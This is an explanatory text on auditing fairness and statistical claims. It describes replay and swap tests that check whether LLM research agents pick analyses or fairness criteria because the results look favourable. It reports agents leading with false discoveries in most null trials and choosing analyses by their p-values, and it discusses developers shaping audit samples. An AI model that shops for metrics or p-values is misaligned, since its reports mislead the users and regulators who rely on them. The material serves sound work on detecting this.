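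Held-out data may also differ from the cases the model is later used on, as in the experiments by Black and colleagues, where gaps grew in a new place. Some criteria are more sensitive to such changes than others. Suppose the share of group B who would repay falls from 20% to 10%, while Model 1's error rates stay the same. Of 1,000 applicants in B, the model would approve 80 who would repay and 45 who would default, so its precision would fall from 80% to 64%. It would fail predictive parity by 16 points but still meet equal opportunity. A certificate based on old records therefore needs an expiry date or regular retests.

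NIST's results also depend on how the photos are taken. False non-match rates rise for dark-skinned people when the lighting is poor, and can rise for very tall or short people when the camera does not adjust to their height. An airport with bad cameras could therefore have larger gaps between groups than NIST found for the same algorithm.

If the developer won't hand over its model, the auditor may have to send the model test cases one at a time. Pitsiorlas (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, developed a statistical test that lets the auditor stop once there is enough evidence that the fairness gap is within or outside the tolerance. Access to the model's scores as well as its decisions greatly reduced the number of cases needed for some fairness metrics, but helped little when the gap was close to the tolerance.

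When auditors send test cases to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can see them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test cases without the auditor's consent. It also suggests that auditors include canary data, which are distinctive items that can later help show whether a model was trained on the test.

Sometimes the developer also supplies the test records, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) warns that the developer can choose them to make an unfair model look fair. In the paper's framework, another body has access to the full dataset and can check whether the auditor's sample is representative.

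*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a procedure in which the lender first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its private records. A public source then issues an unpredictable random number, which determines which records the lender must reveal. The auditor checks these records against the fingerprint. Because the random number is public, outsiders can also check that the auditor did not choose the sample. However, the fingerprint cannot show that the lender's file was complete. If the lender left out some defaulters before publishing the fingerprint, the auditor would have to find them by comparing the file with another source, such as the lender's payment records.

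## Rerunning the agent to see whether its choice follows the results

To check whether a research agent's choice of fairness criterion depends on the results, an evaluator can reset the agent, give it altered data with the same request, and count how often it makes the same choice. Testing the agent's model on new data shows whether a reported gap is real, but not whether the agent would have reported a different criterion if the gaps had been different. Human analysts can't be tested by rerunning them, because they would remember their first analysis. An LLM keeps no memory between runs unless the software around it stores notes.

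Gunsilius and colleagues developed this idea into a statistical method. It estimates how much the agent's choice of an analysis depends on that analysis giving a favourable result, then adjusts the reported p-value for that dependence. They published the method in November 2026, along with their finding that agents led with false discoveries in 54% to 98% of trials where there was no effect to find.

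### How the replay works

1. The user runs the agent on the full dataset. The agent reports one analysis with its p-value and saves a program that repeats only that analysis.
2. The evaluator draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each.
3. The evaluator sorts the subsamples into two sets. The favourable set contains those where the p-value is at least as small as the original one, and the unfavourable set contains the rest.
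4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses each subsample, starting from the original prompt.
5. Each copy describes the statistical model and hypothesis it chose. Only then does it see the original description and judge whether the two match.

No record appears twice in a subsample, because an agent might notice the duplicates and change its behaviour. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to explain the mismatch. The researchers therefore updated such figures for every subsample.

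Let $u$ be the original p-value, $a_1$ the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the original analysis again, and $a_0$ the same share for unfavourable ones. If the effect doesn't exist, a valid p-value is $u$ or less in a share $u$ of datasets. The agent's overall rate of choosing the analysis is then $u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0$, and the selection multiplier compares the favourable rate with it:

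$$\lambda=\frac{a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0},\qquad \text{corrected p-value}=u\,\lambda$$

The corrected p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong among the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis. A multiplier of 1 means that no correction is necessary. Even a moderate preference for small p-values can nearly double the p-value. If an agent chooses an analysis with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is its p-value, it makes that choice half the time, and a reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975.

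### What the correction assumes

The proof requires the people or other units in the data to be independent draws from one population, which excludes time series. The p-value must be valid for an analysis fixed in advance. The agent must carry out its analysis correctly, describe it accurately, and choose it often enough for the evaluator to measure the rate. When the agent is a weaker model, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend that a stronger one check the matches.

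The method also assumes that the multiplier on the subsamples is at least as large as on the full data, apart from an error that disappears as the samples grow. This is harder to defend, because a weak effect in a rival analysis may sway the agent on the full data but be hidden by noise in a small subsample, and more reruns would not fix that.

The proof also assumes that the subsamples become a negligible share of the data as the dataset grows. In the paper's two applications, the subsamples contained over a third of the data (16 of 46 countries and 150 of 410 restaurants). On the immigration data, Luna chose its original analysis in 13 of 20 reruns with every country included, but in only 79 of 500 favourable subsamples. The agent therefore behaved differently with less data, although this doesn't violate the assumption, which concerns a ratio of rates.

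### Does the correction work?

The researchers first replaced the agent with a known rule that chose the smallest of six independent p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Under this rule, a reported p-value of 0.05 should be corrected to 0.22. With 100 reruns on each set of subsamples, the method's conclusion matched that of the exact correction in 98% of 400 datasets.

They then tested it with Luna. A finding counted as significant after correction only if a 95% upper bound on the corrected p-value was below 0.05:

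| Data | Datasets | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials with no effects | 99 | 98% | 5.1% |
| Real studies with a treatment that could have no effect | 102 | 97% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%, but it also missed real effects. A test of employment, chosen in advance, would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time.

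In 19 of the 99 trials with no effects, none of the reruns chose the original analysis again, so the method could not estimate a corrected p-value and treated the finding as not significant. This protects readers from false findings but would also discard a true finding that the agent rarely reports.

The two applications used the immigration surveys and the restaurant data from Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study:

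| Data and agent | Chosen again, favourable subsamples | Chosen again, unfavourable subsamples | Multiplier | Reported p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Restaurants, GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Restaurants, GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Restaurants, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

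When the result on the immigration data was at least as significant as the original, Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often as it did overall. The finding remained significant, so evidence of selection doesn't make a result false. On the restaurant data, the upper bound for Luna's corrected p-value was 0.052, just too high to count as significant.

Sonnet's p-value needed no correction, but if Sonnet was remembering the published analysis, it may have repeated a choice that Card and Krueger made after seeing the full data. Replay would not detect this, because the memory is the same in every rerun.

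### A low multiplier does not clear the agent

The experiment closest to a choice among fairness criteria gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and told it which rule to follow. It obeyed the rule in every rerun. The original analysis was the same each time, with a p-value of 0.026:

| Rule | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the named regression | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
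| Report the most negative result | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The estimates were close to the exact values, but an evaluator could easily misread the multiplier. An agent following the second rule chooses entirely by results, yet its multiplier is only 1.38. Even when the original regression gave a strong result, another was often more negative, so the agent chose that one instead. The multiplier describes how the agent came to report one particular analysis, not its general tendency to select by results.

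### Applying the multiplier to a fairness criterion

Suppose an evaluator reruns the lender's agent on 100 random subsamples of the loan applicants, and the agent leads its report with equal opportunity in 60 of them. Equal opportunity shows the smallest gap of all the criteria in 40 subsamples, and the agent leads with it in 36 of those. The ratio is

$$\frac{36/40}{60/100}=\frac{0.9}{0.6}=1.5$$

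In the other 60 subsamples, the agent leads with equal opportunity 24 times, or 40%. The difference between 90% and 40% is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. The evaluator would have good evidence that the agent's choice follows the results.

However, the evaluator could not correct a reported gap of 2 points to 3 by multiplying it by 1.5. The correction works for p-values because statisticians know how often a valid p-value is small when there is no effect. A fairness gap has no such known distribution. An equivalence test produces a p-value, but it has the required distribution only if the true gap equals the tolerance, so the proof doesn't directly cover equivalence tests either.

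Replay may also miss metric shopping altogether when the gaps are real and far apart, because subsampling then rarely changes which gap is smaller. Model 1 has a 30-point gap in selection rates and no gap in precision. In subsamples with 200 applicants from each group, the selection-rate gap would be the smaller one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws. An agent that always reported the smaller gap would therefore choose predictive parity almost every time, as would an agent committed to predictive parity on principle. Both would have a multiplier of about 1.

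### A proposed swap test

An evaluator could instead change the results deliberately. The swap test described next is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried with group fairness criteria.

The evaluator makes two copies of the lender's dataset with the same applicants and repayment outcomes, but different lending decisions. One copy contains the decisions of Model 1. The other contains those of Model 5, which approves half of each group, so selection rates are equal but precision differs by 42 points. The prompt names demographic parity and predictive parity in random order and asks the agent to lead with one. With 50 runs on each copy, different ways of choosing would give these results:

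| How the agent chooses | Leads with predictive parity, Model 1 | Leads with predictive parity, Model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predictive parity | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| The smaller gap | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The larger gap | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| The criterion named first | About 25 of 50 | About 25 of 50 |

The design adapts an experiment by Luo and colleagues, who used wrong labels to lower one or the other of two metrics. Their metrics were equally good, whereas an agent may have legitimate reasons to prefer one fairness criterion. Comparing the agent's choices between the two copies reduces this problem, because an agent that prefers predictive parity on principle should choose it in both.

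The difference between the two rates has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points with 50 runs per copy, and up to about 10 with 200. The evaluator should also record whether the agent disclosed the other gap, because an agent that leads with one criterion but clearly reports both has not hidden anything.

Some legitimate reasons for choosing a metric depend on the model's decisions. Model 5 lends to far more people in group B who would default than Model 1 does, so an agent might sensibly emphasise precision. This would make the agent more likely to report Model 5's larger gap, which could hide metric shopping from an evaluator but would not be mistaken for it.

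The test would also miss an agent that avoids demographic parity only because the groups' base rates differ, since each group has the same base rate in both copies. To check for this, the evaluator could add a third copy in which the groups have equal base rates.

### Cost, model versions and rewritten prompts

Replay takes a lot of computing because the agent has to repeat its whole search. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. Gunsilius and colleagues used 1,000 reruns for the immigration analysis, about 3,000 per agent for the restaurants, and 24,440 for the 102 datasets from real studies. If each run took ten minutes, 3,000 would take 500 hours of computing time, though an evaluator could run many at once.

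The researchers used a small pilot to decide how many times to rerun the agent on each set of subsamples, which reduced the number of reruns needed by a factor of three to five. A swap test would probably need fewer reruns, because it creates a large contrast between the criteria instead of relying on chance differences between subsamples.

The evaluator must also use the same model, tools and settings as the original run. A newer version of the model may choose differently. For example, the effect of political personas on Claude Sonnet 4.6 disappeared in Sonnet 5.5. Because providers withdraw old models, an evaluator should rerun the agent soon after receiving the report, or a regulator could require developers to use a model whose weights the evaluator can store.

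Replay also can't detect choices the user made before the final run. Suppose the lender first asks for demographic parity, sees the 30-point gap, and rewrites the prompt to ask for predictive parity. Every rerun starts from the new prompt and reports predictive parity, so the multiplier is 1. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the user wrote the prompt without regard to the data. An evaluator would need a record of the earlier prompts to check that assumption.

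*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data fixed and varies the prompt instead. Its "Agentic Bootstrap" collects the analyses that agents try under different prompts and calculates an m-value, which is small if the reported result is extreme compared with the results of those analyses.

Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for Luna's immigration finding from 811 analyses that agents had run under pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. About 12% of the analyses gave results at least as negative as Luna's. Doubling that share to allow for extreme results in either direction gave an m-value of 0.23. The finding was therefore unremarkable among the analyses that agents tried, even though Luna chose it more often when it was significant.

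An m-value depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. For example, adding a strongly anti-immigration prompt could make a negative result look less unusual. For a fairness report, the evaluator could rerun the agent on the lender's data with a neutral request to assess the model. If most of those runs led with the gap in selection rates, that would be evidence that the lender's wording had influenced the choice of criterion.
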